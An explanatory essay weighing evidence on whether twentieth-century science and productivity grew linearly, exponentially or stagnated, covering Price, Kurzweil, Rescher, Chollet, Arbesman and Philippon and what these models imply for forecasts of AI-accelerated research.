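# Whether twentieth-century science and mathematics progressed linearly, exponentially or not at all, and what that implies for forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

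## What it means to say that science grows linearly, exponentially or not at all

The rate of scientific progress is the pace at which research adds to what people know and can do. Economists, historians and researchers in the "science of science", who study research through its papers, citations and careers, have tried to measure that pace for the twentieth century. They have variously described the century's progress as explosive, steady or stalled.

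The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds the explosive view. In Edge's *The Singularity* he claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the whole twentieth century amounted to about 25 years of change at the pace current when he spoke. (A strict doubling every ten years would make it about 14.)

Some evidence for linear growth comes from *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, in which Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) mapped the citations among 213 million publications. Their measure of knowledge grew almost linearly, while the number of publications grew exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued something similar in 1978. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's summary of his view, first-rate discoveries arrive at a constant rate while the resources invested in them grow exponentially.

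Economists such as Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen did much to shape the view that science has stalled, which Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* named. *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?* (Cowen and Southwood, 2019) later surveyed the evidence and was less pessimistic than the book's title. It found that measures of progress per head have mostly slowed, but measures of the world's total progress look healthy.

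People disagree about which quantity measures progress, and about whether to track its growth in absolute amounts or in percentages. Few dispute the raw counts of scientists or papers.

### Three shapes of growth

Progress is linear if the measure rises by the same amount each year, and exponential if it rises by the same percentage each year. Stagnation here means that the yearly gain falls. The invented numbers below are for three fields that start from the same point.

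| Year | Linear | Exponential | Stagnation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 | 240 | 320 | 200 |
| 30 | 320 | 640 | 220 |
| 40 | 400 | 1,280 | 230 |

The table shows no clear difference between these fields after ten years, but after forty the exponential field is more than three times as far along as the linear one. The linear field gains 80 points every decade, which is a 100 percent increase in the first decade but only 25 percent in the fourth. Its progress can therefore be called steady or slowing, depending on whether it is measured in points or percentages.

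Some disputes about whether growth has slowed depend on whether it is measured as a percentage or as an absolute amount. Cowen and Southwood quote Gordon's figures for the American economy, which grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1970 to 2006 and by 1.4 percent a year from 2006 to 2016. The growth rate fell sharply, but the economy had roughly tripled by 2006, so 1.4 percent of it was a larger yearly addition than 3.2 percent had been in 1970.

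An exponential series has a constant doubling time, and dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives a good estimate of it. The number of scientific publications grows by about 4 percent a year and so doubles about every 17 years, according to Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*. Moore's law, the regularity by which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, corresponds to a rate of 35 percent. (Economists usually quote the continuously compounded rate. From one year to the next the increase is about 41 percent.)

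Series that grow exponentially soon run off the top of an ordinary graph, so people plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by the same factor, for example from 1 to 10 to 100. On this axis, exponential growth appears as a straight line and linear growth as a curve that gradually flattens. A straight line on a graph of scientific progress can therefore show either linear or exponential growth, depending on the axis.

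### Effort, volume, importance and effects

"Science" in these arguments can mean any of four quantities. Effort is the number of scientists or the money spent on research. Volume is the number of papers and patents. Importance is how much people learned. Effects are changes outside the laboratory, such as longer lives or higher economic productivity.

Research effort and the volume of papers are easy to confuse because they have grown together. *Science is getting harder*, from the innovation research review New Things Under the Sun, reproduces a chart in which the numbers of papers and authors rise at almost the same rate through the twentieth century, with around two papers per author. A graph of papers is therefore almost a graph of scientists. Researchers have used publication counts to measure both output and effort. Kang and colleagues treat publications as an output to compare with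 knowledge. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb instead counted articles and clinical trials as research effort in their work on medicine, as an OECD report on AI in science points out.

The number of papers and the importance of their findings can grow at different rates. Suppose that a field publishes 1,000 papers this year and that its annual output doubles every seventeen years, but that it settles only ten open questions each year. The number of papers grows exponentially, the total number of answers grows linearly, and the number of answers per paper halves every seventeen years. Observers could correctly report rapid growth, steady progress or decline, depending on which of these they measured. *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022) relays a similar claim about science as a whole, that papers multiply exponentially while the space of ideas grows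 only linearly, or with the logarithm of the number of papers.

It is easy to see how a field could get into this state. Scientists have strong incentives to publish, and a publishable discovery is whatever editors and referees will accept, so journals can fill with small findings if big ones become scarce. Doron-Arad and Mossel looked for repetition directly by comparing more than 26,000 papers from 2015 to 2025 with fixed-size samples of work from the five years before each, and searching for passages close in meaning to earlier ones. Such passages made up about 0.4 percent of the text until 2020 and 1.3 percent in 2025. The share roughly tripled but remained small, the rise coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, and a new result can be described in familiar words. The comparison gives a reason not to treat the number of papers as a measure of originality, but it is only weak evidence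 about how original the papers are.

An idea's importance can also differ from its effects. Cowen and Southwood contrast Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine of 1485, a remarkable idea that had essentially no consequences, with the heavy mouldboard plough, a dull one that fed much of northern Europe. Effects also arrive late. Cowen and Southwood suggest that the output gains of 2018 may come from things people learned in 2004 or even in 1983.

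### Why importance has no natural unit

Different kinds of discovery can't be counted in a common unit, as transistors or bushels of wheat can. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the most influential economic study of the subject, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) therefore defined one idea as whatever raises the measure being studied by a fixed percentage. They call this definition convenient and concede that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

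If progress is measured in percentages, a field that makes linear progress has a dwindling flow of ideas. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment from an economic think tank, objects that exponential growth is an odd default expectation. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so why should the next doubling, which adds another 32 million times the original density, take no more effort than the first? Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) defends percentages on the grounds that if each discovery shrinks the transistor by some fraction of its size, percentage change is the right thing to compare with the number of researchers. That seems reasonable for chips, but it is much harder to say what a one percent improvement in particle physics would be.

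Without a unit of scientific progress, researchers use substitutes such as expert judgement. In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which mattered more, for instance the Compton effect (prize of 1927) or giant magnetoresistance (prize of 2007). This method assesses importance directly, but it yields only a ranking. It doesn't show how much more important one discovery is than another, so it can't distinguish linear growth from exponential. The judges also share their field's blind spots.

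Citation patterns provide a larger record that depends less on personal judgment. Analysts measure how often new papers displace old ones among the most cited, or what share of references goes to work from the last five years. A low or falling value on either measure could have causes other than slower progress. Old papers have had longer to collect citations, reference lists have grown, and an ageing profession may cite what it read when young. The most basic results also drop out of the record because scientists stop citing them. Physicists, for example, no longer cite Newton when they mention gravity.

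That leaves physical and economic outcomes, such as crop yields, years of life saved and transistors per chip. These have units and don't depend on anyone's opinion, but their coverage is limited. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not assemble a record of all the research behind it, which included work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Requiring such a record restricts the cases to narrow goals with matching research budgets, which leaves out most of basic science.

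### Total factor productivity

The broadest outcome measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that measured inputs do not explain. In Cowen and Southwood's example, output grows by ten, land, labour and capital account for three each, and the remaining one is growth in TFP. Economists often use TFP as a proxy for technology, in the hope that it reflects better ideas.

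TFP misses some scientific advances and counts some gains that involve no discovery. A new painkiller that gets people back to work is recorded as more labour, and a surgeon's new headset as more capital. A consultant who teaches old management techniques to a badly run company raises TFP, although nobody has discovered anything. Cowen and Southwood reply that such biases matter little for trends if they stay constant, but they doubt that the biases are constant, since ideas increasingly reach the economy through equipment and education. TFP is also calculated as a remainder, so every error in the other series ends up in it. Cowen and Southwood still judge it the best of the narrowly economic measures.

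### From effort to progress

Judging whether science is getting harder requires comparing progress with the effort that went into it. Research effort, *E*, is either the number of researchers or the number that research spending could have hired, calculated by dividing spending by researchers' wages. The stock of knowledge, *A*, is whatever a given measure treats as accumulated progress, such as chip density or TFP. Economists define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of *A*, divided by *E*.

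Moore's law illustrates this definition of research productivity. Bloom and colleagues treated chip density as growing at a steady 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014 and found that research effort rose 18-fold over the same years. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, even though chip density kept growing at the same rate. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the Progress Forum, a site for people who study progress, responds to readers who took the study as proof of decline by stressing that ideas can become harder to find without this by itself implying stagnation. The definition also measures progress in percentage terms, so research productivity falls even in a field with a constant staff and a constant yearly gain, because that gain is a shrinking share of what the field already knows.

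Economists relate effort to progress with an equation called the idea production function. Charles Jones introduced it, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to data:

dA/dt = θ E^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the gain in knowledge per year, and θ is a constant that fixes the scale. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth, θ E^λ A^(−β).

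The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the yearly gain. If it is lower, some researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". With λ at 3/4, which Bloom and colleagues try as a check, doubling the number of researchers raises the yearly gain by about 68 percent.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly further percentage gains become harder as knowledge accumulates. If research effort stays constant, different values of β produce the shapes in the table. When β is 0, knowledge grows by the same percentage every year, so progress is exponential. When β is between 0 and 1, the yearly gain rises but the percentage falls. When β is 1, knowledge grows by the same absolute amount every year, so progress is linear. When β is above 1, each year's gain is smaller than the last.

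Research effort was not constant in the twentieth century, and growing effort can sustain steady percentage growth even where β is well above zero. Estimating β therefore requires the history of effort as well as the shape of the curve, and that history is unreliable. Erdil and colleagues report that in many practical cases no available measure of effort fits the record of progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort made no difference. They take this as a sign of poor data, not of useless researchers, but it is a reason to doubt any precise value of β.

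Forecasts that AI will speed up science extrapolate from this relation between past effort and past progress. In the equation, AI systems that do research add to *E*. If they raised effective effort tenfold overnight, science would at first progress ten times as fast with λ = 1, but only about three times as fast with λ = 1/2. How long the faster pace lasted would depend on β and on whether effort kept growing.

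*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the equation to AI research, with *A* as the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms make more capable models, which help to find better algorithms, so part of the effort now comes from past progress. Without more human researchers or computing power, growth in *A* can speed up only if this loop outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas. In the paper's model, this means that a 1 percent improvement in the algorithms must raise the pace of further improvement, through more capable models, by more than β percent.

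## The case that progress has been exponential

The oldest evidence for exponential growth in science comes from its literature. In the late 1940s Derek de Solla Price, who later founded the statistical study of science, was teaching mathematics in Singapore and storing the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in his bedroom while his college built a library. He stacked the volumes by decade, starting from 1665, and noticed that the height of the stacks rose exponentially, according to Discover's *The Science of Science*.

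### Price's counts

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, tested for exponential growth in two bibliographies. The first was *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarised new physics papers. Its running total of papers doubled every ten or eleven years, and between 1920 and 1937 it followed an exponential curve very closely. The second covered the theory of determinants and matrices, a branch of algebra. Its total doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant number of papers each year.

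Price attributed the difference to recruitment. A new field attracts researchers in proportion to the activity already in it, so it grows exponentially. When the frontier moves elsewhere, recruitment stops, and a fixed group of people keeps publishing at a constant rate. Science as a whole can keep growing exponentially as long as new fields open up.

Price's 1961 book *Science Since Babylon* extended the pattern to journals. According to Infostory's *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), he found that their number doubled every fifteen years, or grew tenfold every half-century. Gastfriend's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* traces the statistic in its title to the same book. The statistic follows from the doubling time. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every fifteen years, seven-eighths of them started in the last 45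 years, and most of those are still alive. The same would be true at any date during steady exponential growth, so the statistic doesn't show that the present is special.

The most thorough recent estimate comes from Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*. They combined four databases and fitted curves to the cumulative number of publications up to 2018. A single exponential gave growth of 4.10 percent a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years. Letting the rate differ between periods gave a much better fit, with four main phases:

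| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The third phase contains two long depressions and both world wars. Growth recovered afterwards but never regained its nineteenth-century pace, so the literature has grown exponentially without steadily accelerating. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), an earlier study by two of the three researchers, found that the growth rate tripled from each phase to the next. That study counted the references cited in papers, which leaves out uncited work. It also found that publications in one large database, Web of Science, grew by only 2.96 percent a year from 1980 to 2012. The recent rate therefore lies somewhere between 3 and 5 percent a year, depending on the period and on which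 publications a database covers.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that feedback makes technology in general improve exponentially. People use the best tools of one generation to build the next, as when engineers design a new computer on an existing one, so improvement gets faster as the tools get better. Success also attracts money, which speeds up improvement further.

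Progress in any single technique follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises steeply and then flattens as the technique reaches its limits. As those limits approach, the pressure to find a replacement grows, and the replacement begins its own S-curve. In Edge, Kurzweil gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers replaced with transistors when they could no longer shrink the tubes and still maintain a vacuum. He counts five such techniques in twentieth-century computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The overall trend stays exponential because a new technique takes over each time an old one levels off.

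Kurzweil argues that few people expect exponential progress because an exponential curve looks like a straight line over a few years, so even experts project the current pace forward. He calls this the "intuitive linear view". In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation, he recalled that in the tenth year of the fifteen-year Human Genome Project, many sceptics thought they had been proved right, but the project finished on schedule. A fifteen-year project whose output doubles every year has done only about 3 percent of its work after ten years. In 2001 Kurzweil used the same reasoning to predict that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of that time.

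### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted $1,000 would buy. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001, so the points curved upwards even on a logarithmic axis. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* also reports faster-than-exponential improvement in data storage and bandwidth. It could not establish which faster-than-exponential formula fits best, and it questions whether the trends can last.

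Kurzweil's later figures show fast growth, but not the acceleration. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) charts the best machines from 1939 to 2023, and they lie on a roughly straight line on a logarithmic axis. By 2023 a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computation as in 2005. The doubling time was about sixteen months, slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001, though the comparison is rough because the two charts use different criteria for selecting machines. He had also predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over, but in 2024 he still wrote of the transistor's physical limits as lying ahead.

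According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips, averaged across the market, rose by about 49 percent a year in constant prices from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The series stops at the end of 2025 because Epoch's sales estimates for 2026 are still incomplete.

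Other estimates vary with the choice of hardware. Epoch AI's older analysis of graphics processors, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The essay *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* disputes doubling times of two to three years, because a cheap graphics card from 2023 still fits Kurzweil's original trend. Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure the best purchase available or the average one. By either measure, computation has been getting exponentially cheaper for decades, but the evidence that its doubling time keeps shrinking is much weaker.

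The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, calculates what would happen if the doubling time kept shrinking. After fifteen cycles, about 27 years ahead, one doubling would take roughly eight hours and contain as much change as the whole twentieth century. He concludes that exponential patterns persist for a while in isolated areas, such as chips, and that people shouldn't extend them to history at large. Kurzweil answers such objections by saying that growth always stays finite, however abrupt it might look to people at the time. That removes the mathematical problem but gives no reason to believe the forecast.

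### Romer's assumption

Economists have their own reason to expect exponential growth, which comes from the growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990. Romer assumed that the existing stock of ideas helps researchers to produce new ones, in exact proportion to its size:

dA/dt = θ E A

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 0. Suppose 1,000 researchers add 2 percent to knowledge this year. Once knowledge has doubled, the same number of researchers add twice as much in a year, which is still 2 percent of the total.

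The assumption has some appeal because using an idea doesn't use it up. Every physicist can use calculus at the same time, and a new instrument design helps any laboratory that copies it. This shows that old ideas help research, but not that they help in exact proportion to the stock of knowledge, as the model assumes. If β were 0.1 instead of 0, and the research staff stayed constant, the percentage growth rate of knowledge would halve by the time knowledge had increased a thousandfold. If β were slightly below 0, growth would accelerate until knowledge, according to the equation, became infinite at a finite date.

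Kurzweil's essay contains a similar model. He assumes that computing power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, as in Romer's equation. When Kurzweil adds exponentially rising expenditure, his assumptions yield double exponential growth. (The formula he prints is slightly different. It has the square of time in the exponent, which grows faster than an ordinary exponential but more slowly than a double one.)

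Both models therefore predict that more research effort will raise the percentage growth rate. If the number of researchers doubles every 14 years, as the number of publications has since 1952, Romer's equation implies that the growth rate of knowledge also doubles every 14 years. But chip density grew at a steady rate while research effort multiplied. Moore's law is therefore a real case of exponential progress, though it doesn't support Romer's explanation of such progress.

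### What the exponential series measure

Price's counts have a different weakness, which is that the literature grew because there were more scientists. He partly recognised this. He described the number of papers as a rough indication of activity, and he supposed that a field's output was proportional to the number of people working in it. The century-long match between papers and authors that New Things Under the Sun describes supports this. Bornmann and colleagues also cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. Adjusted for co-authorship, the number of papers per scientist had not risen, and in most cases it had fallen.

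Price also noticed that sudden advances by individuals left no significant mark on his curves. His count of physics papers followed a smooth curve from 1920 to 1937, although physicists created quantum mechanics in those years. Because quantum mechanics had no visible effect on the count, the count can't show whether discoveries were becoming more or less important.

Paper counts could still track knowledge if the average paper contributed as much at the end of the century as at the beginning. Price needed a version of this assumption because he gave every paper equal weight. He thought the mix of important and minor papers had stayed about the same over the period he studied, but offered no measurement. People who see exponential progress in these counts and people who see linear progress disagree mainly about whether the average contribution has stayed constant.

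The best reply for the exponential side is to measure what people can do instead of counting papers, because incentives to publish could not have produced the gains in capability. Computation per dollar has grown exponentially for over eighty years. According to Kurzweil, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent, so the price of one genome before the decline would now pay for about 33,000.

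Exponential trends in information technology are harder to extend to science as a whole. Kurzweil says that his law covers all technology, but most of his charts show information technologies, such as memory, communications and the number of computers on the internet. Those fields have an unusual advantage, because a stored number is just as useful when the memory cell is a thousandth of the size, while a meal or a house that small would not be. Fields without this advantage may have no comparable route to repeated doubling.

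Computing and sequencing are also research tools. Cheap sequencing lets biologists read far more genomes, but the number they can read doesn't measure how much they learn about disease. If each tenfold increase in data added the same amount of understanding, exponential improvement in the tool would produce only linear progress in the science.

Even the quantities that do grow exponentially grow at very different rates. Computation per dollar doubles in less than two years, according to Epoch's recent figures, while the scientific literature doubles in 14 to 17 years. The American economy, at its pace before 2006, doubles in about 22 years. Kurzweil's claim that progress as a whole doubles every decade falls between these figures, but the rapid growth of computing is not evidence for it.

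### Price's ceiling

Price himself did not expect exponential growth to last. *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the enlarged edition of his 1963 book, estimates that the size of science grew about 100,000-fold in three centuries. But its main concern is that this growth is logistic, following an S-curve that looks exponential at first and flattens as it nears a ceiling, in this case set by the supply of people and money. In a passage quoted by Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*, Price wrote that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He concluded that "scientific doomsday" was less than a century away.

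Journals fell behind the exponential curve long ago. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) extended Price's line to 2000 and got one million journals, when the actual number was about 40,000. Growth in publications did not slow in the same way. *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year* (Baker and Powell, 2024) describes the growth since 1963 as explosive and contrasts it with Price's warning. Bornmann and colleagues found that a single exponential curve fits the whole literature better than a single logistic curve. However, the logistic curve does slightly better for the physical and technical sciences, and models with several growth phases do better than either.

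Continued growth doesn't yet refute Price. At a doubling time of ten to fifteen years, a hundredfold increase from 1963 takes 66 to 100 years, which puts his deadline between 2029 and 2063. At the measured post-war rate, the cumulative literature grew only about 15-fold between 1963 and 2018. His premise is also hard to dispute, because the number of scientists cannot outgrow the population indefinitely.

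That ceiling applies to human researchers. Kurzweil agrees that unaided people could not keep up with the acceleration he predicts, and expects machine intelligence to take over more of the thinking. His forecast for this century therefore depends on a source of research effort that twentieth-century science did not have.

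## The case that progress has been linear

People who think twentieth-century science progressed linearly usually accept that it grew exponentially in size. Nicholas Rescher made the classic version of their argument in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. He reasoned that because resources grew exponentially while first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate, each doubling of resources yields the same amount of progress. He called this the law of logarithmic returns.

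### From exponential effort to a straight line

Let *P* be a field's progress, *R* the total resources it has used so far, and *k* a constant that fixes how much progress a given percentage increase in resources buys. Rescher's law is then:

P = k ln R + constant

If *R* grows exponentially at rate *g*, its logarithm rises by *g* each year, so progress rises by *kg* each year. Progress is therefore linear, and its slope depends on how fast resources grow, not on how large they are.

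In a hypothetical example from Cotton-Barratt, spending on medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Each 3 percent increase in spending then adds 0.6 months of healthy life, and each doubling adds about 14 months. If spending grew by 6 percent a year instead, the yearly gain would roughly double, to 1.2 months.

Progress slows when a field's budget stops growing. A field that has spent $10 billion and spends another $1 billion a year adds 10 percent to its total in the first year, but only 5 percent once the total reaches $20 billion. Its yearly progress halves, although its annual spending is unchanged. Rescher expected science to slow down in this way when the economy could no longer support growing research budgets.

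Rescher's law depends on what counts as first-rate. According to a review of his later work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the number of findings grows more slowly the higher the standard of quality they must meet. Suppose that a literature grows a hundredfold, from 10,000 papers to a million. If the number of important papers is the square root of the total, it grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. If the number of first-rate results is the logarithm of the total (to base 10), it grows by half, from four to six. In *Epistemetrics* (2006), Rescher concedes that counting only first-rate findings is an oversimplification, because findings vary in importance.

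Lists of great discoveries may also suggest a steady rate of discovery because of how people compile them. A historian with room for ten discoveries per decade will list ten for every decade. Rescher's law would therefore be more convincing if it also followed from something other than such lists.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt derived the same law from a theoretical model of how research problems differ in the effort they require. He discovered Rescher's book only when he looked for earlier work on the model's prediction of logarithmic returns. The model assumes that a field contains many separate problems, and that the effort needed to solve them ranges over several orders of magnitude while their benefits vary less. Researchers solve the easy and valuable ones first.

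A simple case shows why this produces a logarithm. Suppose a field's problems are equally valuable and cost $1 million, $2 million, $4 million and so on, doubling each time. Solving the first three costs $7 million in total, the first four $15 million and the first ten $1,023 million. Each further solution requires the field to roughly double its total spending. If the total doubles every decade, the field solves about one problem per decade.

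*Additive Growth* (Philippon 2022) presents another derivation, from Charles Jones. Suppose that researchers draw ideas at random and only the best one matters, as when breeders test crop varieties and farmers plant the winner. If ideas become half as common with each extra point of quality, doubling the number of draws raises the expected quality of the best idea by about one point, so exponentially growing effort produces linear progress. If ideas instead became half as common each time quality *doubled*, the same growth in effort would produce exponential progress.

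Both derivations rest on assumptions about undiscovered ideas, so they need checking against the history of actual fields. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Roland Wagner-Döbler (2001) compared the number of first-rate contributors to nineteenth-century mathematics and physics with the total number of contributors. A logarithmic law fitted both subjects except in their early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. An early exception is consistent with the limits of Cotton-Barratt's model, which breaks down at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and at its end, where they may be lower.

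This exception matters because, under a square-root law, quadrupling effort doubles progress, so exponentially growing effort still produces exponential progress, at half the growth rate. A science could therefore avoid linear progress for as long as it kept opening new fields.

Wagner-Döbler also found that the relation between effort and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly over time, which he took as a sign that science moves in cycles. For new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, he found constant or even increasing returns. His results support Rescher's law only for work of the highest rank, and they come from the nineteenth century rather than the twentieth. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of a field's progress.

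### Chollet's model of a field

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet tried to explain linear progress with a simulation. He started from the impression that physicists did not understand physics fifty times better in 1990 than in 1940, even though their numbers had grown. He thought progress in those years might even have been slightly less significant than in the previous fifty.

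His imaginary field contains 100 possible discoveries. Each has an impact and requires an amount of effort, both chosen at random from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries with the most total impact that this effort allows. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

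Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, and that exponentially growing resources offset this, making progress linear. But the averages in his simulation don't fall exponentially. The second researcher achieves 39 percent as much as the first, while the third achieves 79 percent as much as the second. If every researcher achieved 39 percent as much as the one before, the combined score of any number of researchers would stay below about 1,310, but the first three in the simulation total 1,357.

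In the model, if researchers take the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort first, total impact grows roughly with the square root of total effort for about the first seventeen researchers. By then they have made nearly all the discoveries whose impact exceeds the effort required. Under this rule, the first three researchers would score about 820, 340 and 260, close to the simulated averages. An exponentially growing workforce would therefore make exponential progress in this field until these discoveries ran out.

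Chollet's result differs from Cotton-Barratt's because he makes a different assumption about how much effort discoveries take. In the field Chollet models, no discovery takes more than twice the average effort, so there is no long series of ever harder problems. He assumed an even spread of effort because he had no data. Whether progress is linear or exponential in such models depends on how effort is distributed across discoveries, a fact about nature that modellers have to assume.

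Chollet anticipated the objection that science doesn't draw on one fixed pool of discoveries. The transistor, for example, opened up a new field of transistor applications. He replied that such paradigm shifts also come from a finite pool. He argued that researchers make the most important shifts first and later ones matter exponentially less, so growing resources expand the supply of discoveries only linearly. This reply relies on the same exponential decline that his simulation fails to produce.

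He also used the model to argue that a self-improving AI would stall. He told readers to take the model for what it was worth, coming from "a random blog". He later added a note to the essay citing Collison and Nielsen's 2018 article on expert judgements of discoveries as data that support the hypothesis.

### How fast discovery gets harder

In 2011, Samuel Arbesman tried to measure how quickly discovery gets harder. He needed fields with complete records of what people had found and when, so he chose mammal species, chemical elements and minor planets such as asteroids. According to The Independent, he used size as a guide to difficulty, because small animals and small rocks are harder to spot. He reversed the scale for elements, since heavy ones are often the hardest to make. He then fitted an exponential curve to the ease of discovery in each field.

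| Field | Measure of ease | Fall in ease per year | Time for ease to halve | Share of variation that the curve explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor planets | Diameter | 2.5% | 28 years | 93% |
| Mammal species | Weight | 2.6% | 27 years | 31% |
| Chemical elements | Inverse of atomic weight | 0.7% | 93 years | 35% |

In Arbesman's account, the pace of discovery depends on how much scientific work is done and how easy discoveries are to make. If the effort to find asteroids doubled every 28 years while the ease of finding them halved, astronomers would keep finding them at a constant rate. If effort grew faster than that, the rate would rise.

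The curve fits the asteroids well and the other two fields loosely. The rates also depend on how size is measured. Arbesman used the diameter of asteroids, but their brightness depends on their area, and using area would have made the yearly fall in ease about 5 percent. Using the length of mammals instead of their weight would have made the fall roughly a third as fast. *Eurekometrics*, a paper on the quantitative study of discovery, calls size a "crude proxy" for difficulty. The measurements therefore support the idea that discovery gets harder by a steady percentage, but they can't show how much extra effort each step requires.

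All three fields are also unusually finite. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Happens if Science Becomes a Low Yield Activity* (2011) suggests that science could escape exhausted fields by moving to new paradigms, but argues that each new paradigm is smaller and more specialised than the last. This argument repeats Chollet's reply, and the article supports it with examples, such as the path from penicillin to specialised chemotherapy, rather than a measurement.

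### Productivity along a straight line

Economists have much longer and more complete data on total factor productivity (TFP). Their standard models assume that TFP grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. Philippon compared this assumption with an additive model, in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount.

He began with the United States after the Second World War, because it was at the technological frontier and has the best data. He fitted both models to the years 1947 to 1983 and used them to forecast 1984 to 2019. Both fitted the first period about equally well, so he needed the forecasts to tell them apart. The exponential model predicted far too much growth, while the linear model stayed close to the actual path.

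If TFP in 1947 is set to 1, it rose by about 0.0245 a year. That was a growth rate of 2.45 percent at first, about 1.2 percent by the late 1980s and 0.9 percent by 2019. Philippon therefore attributes the American productivity slowdown to the mistaken expectation of exponential growth.

Philippon then repeated the comparison for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating each model's trend every year and forecasting ten years ahead. The linear model did better in every country, and the exponential model's errors were 30 to 60 percent larger on average. But many of these countries were catching up with richer ones, and growth tends to slow as a country approaches the frontier, whatever the shape of progress there. The American results are therefore more informative.

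Living standards can rise faster than linearly when TFP grows linearly, because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more machines and buildings, which raise output further. In Philippon's model, output per hour grows by a larger amount each year, even though its percentage growth approaches zero.

### The breaks of 1650, 1830 and 1930

Over the longer record, Philippon found that growth changed pace around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and was close to linear in between, so a single straight line doesn't fit the whole period. For the years before 1890, he built a substitute for TFP from British income per person, using assumptions he calls heroic. The table sets each country's 1890 level to 1.

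| Period | Country | Yearly gain | Gain as a share of the level at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | Britain | 0.0014 | 0.35% |
| 1830–1914 | Britain | 0.0058 | 0.8% |
| 1890–1933 | United States | 0.017 | 1.7% |
| 1933–2019 | United States | 0.057 | 3.3% |

He links the later breaks to general purpose technologies, inventions such as electric power that change much of the economy at once. The break around 1650 came before the Industrial Revolution and may partly reflect longer working hours, which his data for that period don't include.

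One of these breaks came around 1933, when the yearly American gain more than tripled. Growth over the twentieth century as a whole was therefore not linear, although it was close to linear in the last two-thirds. Over several centuries, the gains have grown even relative to the level already reached. Philippon therefore proposes a mixed model in which growth is linear within an era and each year has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of starting a new one. When a new era begins, the yearly gain is set in proportion to the level TFP has reached by then. A forecast from this model depends heavily on whether another break is coming, and the model gives no way to predict one.

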